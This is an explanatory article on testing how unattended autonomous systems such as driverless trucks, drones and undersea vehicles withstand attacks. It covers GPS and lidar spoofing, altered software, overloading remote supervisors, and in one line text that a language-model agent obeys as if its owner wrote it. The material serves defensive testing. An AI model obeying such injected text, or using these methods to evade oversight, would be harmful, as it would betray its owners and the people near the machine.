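# Testing how unattended autonomous systems withstand attacks on their sensors and software

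## What changes when nobody is watching

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a delegated task without outside control. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, undersea survey vehicles, satellites and software agents built on language models. Many operate unattended for minutes, days or months, meaning that no person monitors them closely enough to notice an attack and intervene in time. Testers attack these systems with false signals or altered software and measure whether they detect the attack, limit the damage and resume their tasks without help.

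Ordinary reliability testing deals mostly with random faults, but an attacker chooses when to attack and which weakness to exploit. When a system runs unattended, there is also nobody present who might notice the attack.

### The loop and the ways into it

Autonomous systems generally run in a loop. They sense their surroundings, interpret the measurements, plan and act, and the action changes what they sense next. Military writers call this the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the department's own test teams, illustrates the loop with an undersea vehicle. Sensors turn physical signals into data, software compares the data with a stored model of the world and selects a course of action, and motors or transmitters carry it out. Delay, noise or miscalibration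 in one component can cause growing errors in all the others.

A machine makes decisions well before the step that engineers label "decide". Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that perception software must decide whether a sensor reading indicates any objects and, if so, what kind and how many. If the machine then does the wrong thing, an outside observer cannot tell whether the fault lies in the sensor, the perception, the reasoning or the final choice.

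An attacker can feed a machine false inputs without damaging it. In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends a sensor a false signal that the system takes for a real measurement. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a demonstration on a University of Texas drone. A radio signal from half a mile away made the drone's GPS receiver report that the aircraft was rising straight up. The autopilot corrected for the false climb, which allowed the person running the spoofer to force the drone downward. Other false inputs exploit the software that interprets the data, such as an image that makes a learned model misread a road sign, or text that a language-model agent obeys as if its owner had written it.

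An attacker can also compromise the software. Altered code, settings, maps or updates can make the machine misuse accurate measurements. They can also falsify measurements after the sensors have delivered them, along with the status reports sent back to base. A second, independent sensor may expose a false radio signal, but an intruder who controls the main computer may be able to change both sensors' readings and the comparison between them.

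### How supervision lapses

The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and steps in only when something looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, the system works without oversight. One machine may pass through all three levels on a single trip. In the department's example, a driverless cargo vehicle drives alone on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a control room so that a remote operator can take it past the roadworks. In its guidebook, the department therefore tells testers to run a system with and without people, to test the transitions, and to include cases in which the design requires a person to intervene and nobody does.

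Those cases are the important ones for security, because a supervised system can become unsupervised without anybody deciding that it should. The simplest cause is lost radio contact. Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011, and Shepard and colleagues relay an Iranian engineer's claim that jamming had first cut the drone's links to its American operators, which pushed it into an autopilot mode that relied on GPS alone. The claim comes from an interview and does not establish what happened, but it describes a plausible sequence in which the attacker cuts off the supervisor before deceiving the machine. Testing radio jamming and GPS spoofing separately, each with the other signal intact, would miss this sequence.

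Delay can have the same effect even when the link is working. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts the median one-way delay between its vehicles and its US-based assistance centres at about 150 milliseconds. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 2.5 metres in that time, which hardly matters. But if the operator then needs ten seconds to look at a screen and grasp the situation, the vehicle travels another 167 metres. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machine decisions may be too rapid or too remote for adequate oversight, and they recall a fatal accident in which an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian and the safety driver on board was not able to intervene.

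Each machine also gets less supervision when one person looks after many. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, or somewhat fewer if part of the fleet is parked. According to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, the agents answer specific requests from the vehicle, and its software can use or reject their advice. This may work well for an odd traffic situation, but it can miss spoofing. A vehicle whose software finds nothing wrong with a false position sends no request, so no agent will check it unless the company monitors the fleet in some other way.

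A surge of requests from vehicles can overwhelm the people who answer them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog and delayed some answers. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes robotaxis stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

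No attacker was involved in this, but one could aim for the same result. In a hypothetical case, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute, so if 1,000 vehicles ask for help at once, the last waits about seven minutes. Requests are also likely to bunch together because, as Sparrow and colleagues note, machines that share a design and training tend to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment. Anyone who can trigger the same request across a fleet can overload its supervisors.

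Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters after the outage that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators in 2026, argues that a vehicle with no safety driver needs far stricter remote-assistance safeguards than one with a human backup. Both proposals would strengthen remote supervision, which is worth doing, but neither would help a machine that is out of contact.

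### The security work of an attentive operator

A good operator does a lot of security work without thinking of it that way. She notices implausible readings, checks them against another source, and dismisses the alarm that goes off every time the sun is low. She improvises when the plan stops making sense and calls someone when she can't handle a problem herself.

Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, used an interactive testbed to study whether people can detect GPS spoofing by working out a drone's location from its camera picture and comparing it with the position GPS reports. They concluded that this kind of human help is viable. Participants followed two dominant strategies, with no significant difference between them in correct detections. Operators can therefore help, at least on a testbed, but they are far from perfect.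 The Department of Defense warns, in discussing missile defence, that operators with seconds to respond may trust a system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. An unattended machine should therefore be compared with an attentive operator who has enough time, which is more than many supervised systems have in practice.

When that operator is absent, each of her habits becomes a function that the machine must perform and a tester must check.

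| What the operator does | What the machine must do instead | What the tester must check |
|---|---|---|
| Notices implausible readings | Compare each reading with physical limits and with earlier readings | Whether it flags a false reading, and how soon |
| Cross-checks | Compare sources that do not depend on one another | Whether the comparison still works when an attacker controls one source |
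| Dismisses false alarms | Tell an attack from glare, a tunnel or a worn part | How often it abandons a mission when nothing is wrong |
| Improvises | Find another route, sensor or plan | Whether it copes with situations that its designers did not script |
| Calls for help | Report the problem and stay safe in the meantime | What it does when no answer comes |

Sparrow and colleagues point out that organisations used to rely on human training, judgment and common sense to avoid some failures, and now need explicit assurance against them through testing. Improvisation is probably the hardest human ability to replace. Testers can specify the physical limits on a truck's speed, but they cannot list every sensible thing a person might do when a road is closed and the map is wrong.

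The machine's work falls under four functions, which testers need to examine separately:

- **Resist:** continue to operate correctly despite the attack.
- **Detect:** register that something is wrong while there is still time to act.
- **Respond:** limit the harm, for instance by ignoring a suspect sensor, slowing down or stopping.
- **Recover:** return to trustworthy operation, or end the mission safely, with no person's help.

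A system that detects an attack may still fail to withstand it or record it. A drone that detects spoofing within a second gains little if it has no other way to navigate. A ship that resists a false signal without recording it gives its owners no warning of the next attempt. Designers often assign part of the response to runtime assurance, a simple, separately checked monitor that can take control from a complex controller. Resistance can also weaken as software and surroundings change, which is why the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for monitoring to ensure that fielded systems continue to "resist interference by unauthorized parties".

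### The Defense Department's diagnosis

In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that adversaries can disrupt, deny or deceive the datalinks on which autonomous systems often rely, and that small but clever changes to inputs can easily deceive machine-learning components. The department adds that these systems may often operate with little or no human oversight, so the operator's traditional "sanity check" on information may be absent. Self-diagnosis and mitigation then have to replace that check, but the department says few proven techniques exist for testing either.

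This is the judgment of an organisation that buys and tests such systems, and it does not rest on a published count of techniques or trials. The guidebook covers military systems that act physically in the world and excludes commercial systems and business software, so its judgment may not apply to robotaxis or software agents, although the reasoning behind it is not specific to military systems. The same guidebook lists thirteen methods that can help with exploitable vulnerabilities, including adversarial testing, formal verification and assurance cases (structured arguments that link a claim about a system to its evidence). However, testers lack a record showing which methods reliably reveal whether a machine can recognise that it is being deceived.

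Sparrow and colleagues argue that the possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and actions are too many to test exhaustively. Random sampling does not solve this, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service, "even in the absence of an adversary", and an adversary will seek out the rare combination that fails. Simple systems mostly avoid the problem. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which traditional testing can handle because they respond to fairly simple thresholds on a sensor that engineers understand well. For complex systems, they want instruments inside the decision software to show testers why a machine acted as it did, since a vehicle that stops during a spoofing test may have detected the false signal or may have stopped for a plastic bag.

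The department also says that when testers neglect these vulnerabilities, systems look effective in early, highly controlled tests of their parts and then fail in realistic conditions, and their owners misjudge how much human oversight the systems need.

### A truck out of contact

In an invented example, a driverless cargo truck travels 90 km in 90 minutes at a steady 60 km/h. A control room supervises it by radio at the start and end of the trip, so a person is on the loop for those stretches. For the middle half of the trip, the 45 minutes from kilometre 22.5 to kilometre 67.5, the truck is out of contact and the person is out of the loop.

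The truck carries satellite navigation, cameras, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. It also has wheel odometry, which calculates distance from wheel turns. Together these provide the data for the cross-checks that an operator would otherwise make. A false satellite signal does not change the wheel odometry or the camera images. But small errors in odometry and inertial measurement add up over distance, so the truck cannot treat every disagreement with the satellite position as an attack. An intruder in the main computer could falsify all the readings together.

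Suppose the software detects a false position at minute 30 and sends an alarm. If the truck drives on, the control room receives the alarm at minute 67.5 at the earliest, after the truck has driven another 37.5 km. If the truck stops, the alarm does not get through, and the control room learns that something is wrong only when the truck fails to reappear.

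## Choosing which attacks to test

Nobody can list every possible attack on the truck, let alone test them all at every point on the route, in all weathers and in every combination.

Security teams often start from catalogues of known attacks. STRIDE, a checklist from software security, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes combining STRIDE with CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, for the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. Catalogues help testers remember familiar attacks, but the lists are long and don't show which attacks matter most on a particular trip.

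Testers can shorten the list by first identifying the outcomes the owner most needs to prevent, then the attacks that could contribute to them. For the truck, these outcomes are a collision, theft, arrival at the wrong destination and an abandoned trip. Testers can postpone testing attacks that cannot contribute to any of these.

### From losses to scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working backwards in this way. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described it in a 2018 handbook. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the method assumes unsafe interactions between components can cause an accident even if no component has failed. This makes it suitable for studying attacks, since a satellite receiver that reports a spoofed position may be working correctly.

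The first step is to define the losses and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. The Department of Defense counts anything of value to a stakeholder as a possible loss, including the mission and its security, so theft counts as well as collision. Hazards for the truck include leaving its authorised route and standing still where nobody can see it. Each hazard gives the designers a constraint to enforce, such as "the truck must stay on its route even when its satellite position is wrong".

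In step two, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The control room commands the truck's driving software, which commands the steering, brakes and motor, while sensor readings and status reports flow the other way. The truck needs a second diagram, without the control room, for the stretch between kilometre 22.5 and kilometre 67.5. Analysts should also include the server that sends software and map updates, because those updates can change how the driving software steers.

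Step three is to go through every command and find the conditions in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is given at all, because its timing or order is wrong, or because it lasts too long or too short a time. For the command to stop, this gives:

- The truck does not stop for a person in the road.
- The truck stops on a clear road, out of contact, where thieves are waiting.
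- The truck stops too late to avoid a vehicle ahead.
- The truck stays stopped long after the obstacle has gone.

Analysts look for causes only in step four. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides the causal scenarios into two types: the controller issues an unsafe command, or the equipment does not properly receive or carry out a command. Thomas and Ryan Bowers, a US Air Force flight-test engineer, describe an example of an unsafe command in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). A drone short of fuel abandons its landing because its software, which estimates the crosswind from sideways motion at altitude, calculates that the wind is too strong to land. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he or she expects the drone to land and does not order it down. The drone may then run out of fuel even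 though nothing has broken.

The same reasoning applies to the truck's unwanted stop. An attacker could make the lidar report an obstacle that is not there, alter the map to mark the road as closed, or forge a stop command from the control room. For the truck that fails to stop, analysts would also consider an intruder who blocks the brake command before it reaches the brakes.

The security variant, STPA-Sec, adds such deliberate causes to the analysis. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Young and Leveson shift the focus from the threat to the system structure that allowed it to cause a loss. Somebody will always own a spoofer, so the weakness to fix in the truck would be software that chooses its turns from satellite position alone, on a stretch where nobody can correct it. Fixing that weakness also protects against attacks that falsify the position in ways the analysts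 never thought of.

To turn each scenario into a test, testers choose the false information to introduce, the place on the route, the state of the radio link and the command to watch. For the unwanted stop, they might present a false obstacle at kilometre 40 with the radio off and record whether the truck stops, for how long, and what it does next.

### The aircraft with a neural network at the controls

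In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron first flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks. Engineers had trained the networks in simulation with deep reinforcement learning, which rewards software for good results over many trials. The networks commanded the aircraft's roll, pitch and throttle.

Bowers and Thomas describe the protections already in place. Limiters clipped each command to a permitted range, an automatic mechanism switched the network off if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. The analysts treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and checked whether these protections could handle whatever it did. Testers can take the same approach to driving software that an intruder may have altered.

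The limiters checked the size of each command but allowed dangerous combinations. They also did not store earlier commands, so they could not prevent oscillations that grew with each correction. Testers could not easily change the limits of the automatic switch-off, so they could test it only by pushing the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot could not directly see what the network was doing, and the network was not always in control when the display showed "autonomy mode".

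According to the Department of Defense, the analysis uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The team did the analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, so those reviews had missed these issues. But the department does not report how serious each issue was, and no second team applied a different method to the same aircraft. STPA was therefore useful here, but another method might have found the same issues.

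The analysis also dealt with unsafe behaviour in general rather than attacks, and people supervised the flights. A flight-test team can add a rule for the remote pilot, but a truck that is out of contact has no pilot to follow one, so most corrections would have to be built into the truck. Bowers and Thomas write that some issues needed "band-aids" because the aircraft's design was already fixed, and they recommend doing the analysis during design.

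### Specifying the attacker

Testers need to state the attacker's access, knowledge, equipment, time and number of attempts, because the result can't be interpreted without them. "The truck withstood satellite spoofing" could describe a test against a hobbyist with one attempt or a test against a team that has an identical truck to practise on.

An attacker's access can be physical or through a login. A thief beside the road can send signals to an unattended truck's sensors, while a supplier's employee may be able to alter its software without going near it. Their equipment limits what either of them can do with that access.

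Researchers often call an attack white-box if the attacker knows how the target works inside, black-box if the attacker can only observe it from outside, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles and defences against them. They find that many studies assume white-box access and that black-box versions of attacks are usually weaker. They doubt one satellite-spoofing attack because it relies on the victim's own lidar image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. Tests can therefore assume an attacker who is too strong, as well as one who is too weak.

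Knowledge of the defence needs its own entry, because an attacker may know every detail of the truck's vision software and nothing about the check that compares its sensors. Suppose that the truck compares satellite position with wheel odometry:

- An attacker unaware of the defence makes the satellite position jump by 500 metres, and the comparison exposes it.
- An attacker aware of the defence knows that some comparison takes place, so she shifts the position gradually, but has to guess how large a disagreement the truck will tolerate.
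- An adaptive attacker knows the comparison and its limit, and designs the false signal to stay below the limit or corrupts the odometry as well.

It makes sense to run the cheapest attacks first. A truck that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about its defence needs repair before anyone pays for an adaptive attack. Passing that test is only evidence that the truck can withstand people who copy existing attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can undermine even defences built into sensor hardware, including those in newer lidars.

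The time an attacker has depends partly on access. A transmitter at a fixed spot with a range of 500 metres covers a one-kilometre stretch of road, which the truck crosses in a minute. An attacker following in a car has the full 45 minutes that the truck is out of radio contact.

Unattended operation also lets an attacker make more attempts. An attentive operator who notices one strange reading can stop the truck and send help, so the attacker might get one or two tries. On the unattended stretch, a failed try may have no consequences for her. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, an attempt every three minutes for 45 minutes gives her 15 tries and a 54% chance of at least one success.

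Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an attack that the truck's design blocks completely achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The attacker may have only one trip to work with if staff read the truck's logs after every delivery and act on them, but she can come back the next day if nobody reads them. A red team that gets only one attempt is therefore testing something closer to a supervised truck.

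### How errors spread or disappear

Fooling a sensor causes a loss only if the error carries through everything between the sensor and the wheels. Zhang and colleagues trace this with a graph for each attack, in which the nodes are errors and the links are the conditions under which one error causes the next. They also record properties of each error, such as how precisely the attacker controls it and whether it persists from one sensor frame to the next.

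Their main example is a false vehicle that an attacker creates in a car's lidar data. To cause hard braking directly, the false vehicle would have to appear very close, and creating one within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. But an attacker can place a moving false vehicle further away. The tracking software, which links detections over time, fills the gaps between them and turns an intermittent error into a steady one. The prediction software then predicts that the false vehicle will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision. Without tracking and prediction, the braking logic might have ignored the error.

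Other components can stop an error caused by an attack from affecting how the vehicle drives. If an attacker removes an obstacle from the lidar data, a camera may still detect it, and software that combines data from the two sensors can keep the obstacle. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, does not predict the path of an object that is barely moving, so an attack that relies on the software predicting sudden movement by a parked car would fail. Researchers who test a simplified chain of components can miss such protections. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's position) in the review, only four had been tested against a system that combined sensors. The other 55 may still work on such systems, but their published success rates are poor evidence of how often they would succeed against the truck, which carries several kinds of sensor.

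Zhang and colleagues also identify 12 attack paths that earlier research had neglected, and tested three of them on recorded driving data. Switching a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, so the software stopped predicting its movement. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a detector miss a vehicle ten metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made another car appear likely to accelerate towards it. The researchers introduced these errors directly into the software, so they showed that the errors can spread, but not whether an attacker could produce them on the road.

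Two neglected attack paths that they did not test are especially relevant to the truck. One combines false satellite signals with interference to the inertial sensors, which would corrupt two of the sources the truck compares. The other is a planned sequence of attacks, for example to keep a vehicle stuck at an intersection. An attacker has a better chance of completing a long sequence if nobody is watching.

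The review excludes attacks that arrive over a network. It also excludes vehicles in which a single neural network handles everything from camera input to steering. For intrusions, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader classification with four layers: sensors and motors, operating systems and communication software, decision-making, and cloud services and data. Errors can spread between these layers in either direction. An altered map from the cloud can cause a wrong turn, and a false lidar signal can corrupt decisions higher up.

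Testers can use this to save work. A spoofed satellite signal, an altered map and compromised software could all make the truck's estimate of its position wrong by 200 metres. Testers can insert that error directly to find out whether the rest of the truck can tolerate it. If it can, attacks that produce only that error become less urgent; otherwise, testers need to find out which attackers can cause the error.

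### Ranking attacks on the truck

Even after this work, there will be more scenarios than a test budget can cover. The US military ranks them with mission-based cyber risk assessments, which judge attacks by their effect on the mission. Sarah Standard, an official in the Pentagon's testing office, gives an example in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025), using a fictional system that manages emergency vehicles.

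Analysts rate each way into the system from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and again for the adversary's skill. The vehicles' internal network gets a 4 for feasibility because it cannot authenticate messages, although an attacker needs physical access or sophisticated remote techniques. The USB ports get a 1, even though the adversary is skilled, because they are disabled and filled with epoxy. The team then considers how a successful attack would affect the mission, such as by leaving dispatchers without vehicle locations, and designs a test for that effect. Testers simulate an attack on the internal network, cut all communication with the compromised vehicle and measure whether the system isolates it, switches to a limited mode and continues to report locations.

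For an unattended machine, the ranking also needs to include whether anyone could intervene. The scores below are invented and assume a thief who wants the truck's load and has no inside access. Consequence runs from 1 for a delay to 5 for injuries, with 4 for a lost truck or load. Attacker cost is scored so that 5 is the cheapest. The total score is consequence times attacker cost, doubled if nobody could intervene in time.

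| Attack | Consequence | Attacker cost (5 = cheapest) | Could anyone intervene? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake obstacle stops the truck out of contact, and thieves take the load | 4 | 5 | No | 40 |
| False satellite position sends the truck to the wrong destination while it is out of contact | 4 | 3 | No | 24 |
| Altered software update causes a collision | 5 | 2 | No | 20 |
| False satellite position sends the truck off course near the depot | 4 | 3 | Yes, the control room | 12 |
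| Jamming keeps the truck out of contact after kilometre 67.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes, once the truck is late | 4 |

The highest-ranked attack may need only cardboard, and it works because the truck does something that is usually safe. Jamming ranks last because on its own it only causes a delay, but combined with a false satellite position it could extend the unattended stretch from 45 kilometres to 67.5. Important combinations therefore need their own rows. The scores are only a way to order the work, so scoring an injury 25% higher than a stolen load does not mean it is exactly 25% worse.

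The ranking depends on who does it. An analyst who thinks the thief could buy a login stolen from the truck's software supplier might raise the update's cost score from 2 to 3, which would lift its total from 20 to 30 and put it ahead of satellite spoofing. In the standard's example, supply-chain attacks score 5 for feasibility, and a 5 here would put the update at the top with 50. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise, and that the method does not itself produce probabilities or severities.

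Working independently reduces this dependence. Zhang and colleagues had two experts draw each graph separately, then compare their versions and settle the differences. Fifteen security researchers then reviewed graphs for papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% judged the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, though only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. Approving a finished graph is easier than producing the same one from scratch, so this is weak evidence that two separate teams would choose the same attacks. Two teams could each rank the truck's attacks, compare their lists, and first test the attacks where a disagreement would change the plan.

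A wider range of participants also helps. Bowers and Thomas recommend inviting operators, the test team and system experts, and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis. The Pentagon's "cyber table top", which *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides* describes as a wargame-like exercise followed by analysis, is another way to challenge the analysts' assumptions. Analysts should record the reason for every score so that others can dispute it and testers can correct it when results come in. For example, if the truck recognises cardboard and drives past safely, that attack should move down the table.

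These methods will not reveal an attack that everyone involved has overlooked. Testers can set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for a red team that has not seen the ranking and chooses its own attacks. If the red team keeps causing losses in ways the table doesn't list, the analysts need to revisit the control structure before refining any scores.

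## Setting up a test with no operator in it

People watch an unattended system during a test, but not in service. When the system is a driverless truck, for example, testers follow it on screens, its engineers wait nearby and somebody holds an emergency stop. If any of them helps, even by restarting a frozen sensor, the test no longer measures how the truck performs alone.

Other trials are meant to let engineers help. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, had five companies test drones and radios under simulated jamming in Alaska. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that officials wanted to see whether the companies could respond to a failure and come back the next day with something better. Several made progress over the four days. This is a good way to develop a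 drone, but it doesn't show what the drone would have done without its engineers.

### Keeping hands off

The team first has to cut the link to the control room, which for the truck means no contact from kilometre 22.5 to kilometre 67.5. Testers should block the signal rather than send a command to switch off the radio, because the driving software may handle an orderly shutdown better than a sudden loss of signal. On other runs they can delay the signal by ten seconds, so that commands from the control room arrive after the situation has changed. The testers' own safety radio should carry only data from the truck and a stop command to it, and the driving software must have no access to that radio, because otherwise the truck would still be in contact.

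Testers also need to write down, before the first run, when they may intervene. At 60 km/h, the truck needs about 60 metres to stop if a safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the truck then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The rule might therefore be to take over if the truck is 60 metres from a person or parked vehicle in its path and has not begun to brake. With a vague rule such as "intervene if it looks dangerous", a nervous tester will stop runs that a calmer one would let continue.

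An automatic monitor can apply such a rule more consistently. The Department of Defense recommends such monitors, which it calls runtime assurance, to keep tests safe. The monitor's actions are part of the truck's own response if the truck will carry the same monitor in service, but every takeover is an intervention if testers fitted the monitor only for the trial.

Every intervention, even wiping a lens or restarting a program, counts as a failure to cope alone. Suppose that in 20 runs under attack the truck arrives 13 times, stops safely by itself four times and needs a takeover three times. It coped in 17 of 20 runs, or 85%, but a team that discards the takeovers as interrupted runs will report 17 out of 17. Counting a takeover as a failure may be unfair to a truck that would have recovered a second later. Testers can recreate the situation in simulation to see what might have happened,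 and report that separately, but they shouldn't change the count.

Developers should not know when an attack will come, or whether a given run includes one. If they know, they can make the alarms more sensitive beforehand or watch for trouble at the right moment. Somebody outside the development team can draw the times at random and share them only with the person responsible for safety on the range. The developers hand over the software before the series starts and do not change it until the series ends. Runs without an attack also show how often the truck raises a false alarm. The attack equipment should stay fitted and switched on during those runs, in case the truck reacts to the equipment rather than the attack.

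Each run should last for the whole unattended period. A false position that drifts by ten centimetres a second is 60 metres wrong after ten minutes and 270 metres wrong after 45, so a ten-minute test could end before the truck leaves the road. Some attacks should start late, when errors in wheel odometry have built up and the truck has to tolerate a larger difference between its odometry and satellite positions. In a full run, testers can also check whether a truck that stopped at minute 30 is still in a safe condition at minute 67.5.

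Few teams can afford a full live trial of a vessel that stays at sea for months. They can simulate the whole voyage faster than real time and reserve live trials for shorter stretches. But the simulation will include wear, fouling and failing batteries only if somebody has modelled them.

### Records the machine cannot alter

An intruder who can make the truck report that it is healthy may also control its logs. Even without an intrusion, if the truck accepts a false satellite position, it will log that position, and a team with no other record will conclude that the truck stayed on its route.

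Testers therefore need to track the truck from outside. Roadside cameras, radar or a laser surveying instrument can measure its position without using any data from it. A satellite tracker on the roof is cheaper, but it fails if the false signal reaches it as well. A false signal can also set clocks wrong, because satellite signals supply the time. *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, the European Space Agency's account of a live test event, describes smart watches that appear to jump to a different time. Testers should give each recorder its own clock and set it before the run.

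A separate onboard recorder can store copies of the sensor outputs and of the commands to the steering, brakes and motor. It needs its own power supply and a one-way connection, so that software on the main computer can't erase or change the recording. Suppose the roadside radar places the truck 40 metres off its route at minute 33. If the recorder shows that satellite position and wheel odometry disagreed, and the truck's log shows the same disagreement but no alarm, the truck's software received the conflicting data but didn't act on it. If the log shows two matching positions instead, something changed the data after it left the sensors.

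The truck's movement can help reveal an attack. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) includes a method for debugging control software that uses data on how the vehicle moves as an indicator of attack. An intruder can easily change a status report but would find it much harder to hide a swerve from a roadside camera.

These records show what the truck did and what data it had, but they don't fully explain its decisions. To explain those, testers need instruments inside the decision software, as Sparrow and colleagues call for. The Department of Defense calls this "cognitive instrumentation", and testers can use it to tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. If the truck stops during a spoofing test, the most useful entries would show which position sources it had rejected, how uncertain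 its position estimate was and what triggered the stop.

The department describes this as an emerging solution and says resources for it are lacking. It refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI, which deals with similar problems. The department also warns that the instruments can produce an overwhelming amount of data and may still not make a learned component understandable. Developers have to build the instruments in, which takes specialised engineering.

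Instruments inside the software have two further drawbacks for security tests. First, they use computing time, so a truck that carries them only during testing may respond differently in service. Leaving them in place avoids this and also provides logs from the fleet after release. Second, they usually run on the computer that an intruder would attack. Their records are good evidence in a test of false sensor signals, but in an intrusion test they need to be checked against the separate recorder.

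### Four places to run a test

Most teams can't run every attack on a real truck, so they divide the work among four environments. A software simulation runs the driving software in a modelled truck and world. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the truck's real computers to the simulated truck and world. A surrogate is a smaller or cheaper vehicle that runs the same driving software. On a live range, testers use the truck itself.

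All four allow closed-loop tests, in which the truck's actions change what it senses next. Replaying a recorded drive doesn't allow this, because if the software brakes for a false obstacle, the recording continues as though the truck had kept moving. Testers therefore can't see what the braking would have led to.

| Environment | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Attacks it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
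| Software simulation | High to build, very low per run | Exact, if testers control all random values | Depends on the models of sensors, vehicle and surroundings | False sensor values, altered maps, forged commands, compromised software |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Moderate | High, with small differences in timing | Real computers and timing, simulated world | The same, plus intrusion into real computers and networks, and false signals fed to real receivers by cable |
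| Small surrogate vehicle | Moderate | Limited by weather, light and wear | Real sensors and movement, but different size, speed and weight | Physical attacks on sensors at short range, and intrusions into shared software |
| Live range | Highest | Lowest | Real vehicle in real surroundings | Any attack that law and safety allow |

Simulation is the only one of the four in which thousands of runs are practical. The Department of Defense recommends that the simulation run the exact software used in the vehicle, and that someone other than the developer own the simulation. But the department says that simulation tools for realistic tests of autonomous systems are undeveloped or at an early stage. A simulation may model the road well but not how a lidar responds to an attacker's laser. Testers can still insert a false obstacle, but they have to assume that an attacker could create it.

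Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal timing problems. If a comparison between sensors takes 50 milliseconds on a desktop computer but 400 milliseconds on the truck's busy computer, the truck travels 6.7 metres instead of 0.8 before the comparison finishes.

The department suggests a series of surrogates for testing aircraft software, from simulated physics through a small uncrewed aircraft to the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter jet. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply realistic flight data to the software at an early stage. Roberts built a small-scale test bed for research on driverless shuttles and attacked it. Tests on a model truck can show that the software accepts a false obstacle, but not whether a loaded truck would stop in time or roll over if it swerved.

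### An underwater vehicle in simulation

Seawater blocks most radio signals, including those from satellites, so a submerged vehicle is normally out of contact. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021), a Johns Hopkins University dissertation, presents a simulation test bed for such vehicles called DESCRETE (Digital Environment for Simulated Cyber Resilience Engineering, Test and Experimentation). Siil designed it to study faults and attacks at the level of the whole system, and assumes that the vehicle has to handle them without a human operator.

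The vehicle in Siil's main example works in underwater tourism and follows a planned tour. Siil scores the tours, so a test can show how an attack affects the tour as well as the vehicle's components. A separate resilience module validates the tour plan, monitors the tour, and issues warnings or makes minor corrections. As a last resort, it can permanently override the software it supervises. These steps closely match the four functions of resisting, detecting, responding and recovering.

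Siil reports details of recovered tours separately, so readers can distinguish rescues by the module from ordinary successes. The truck's testers should do the same. If a truck reaches its destination only because a backup monitor took over, it needed no human help, but its main driving software still failed.

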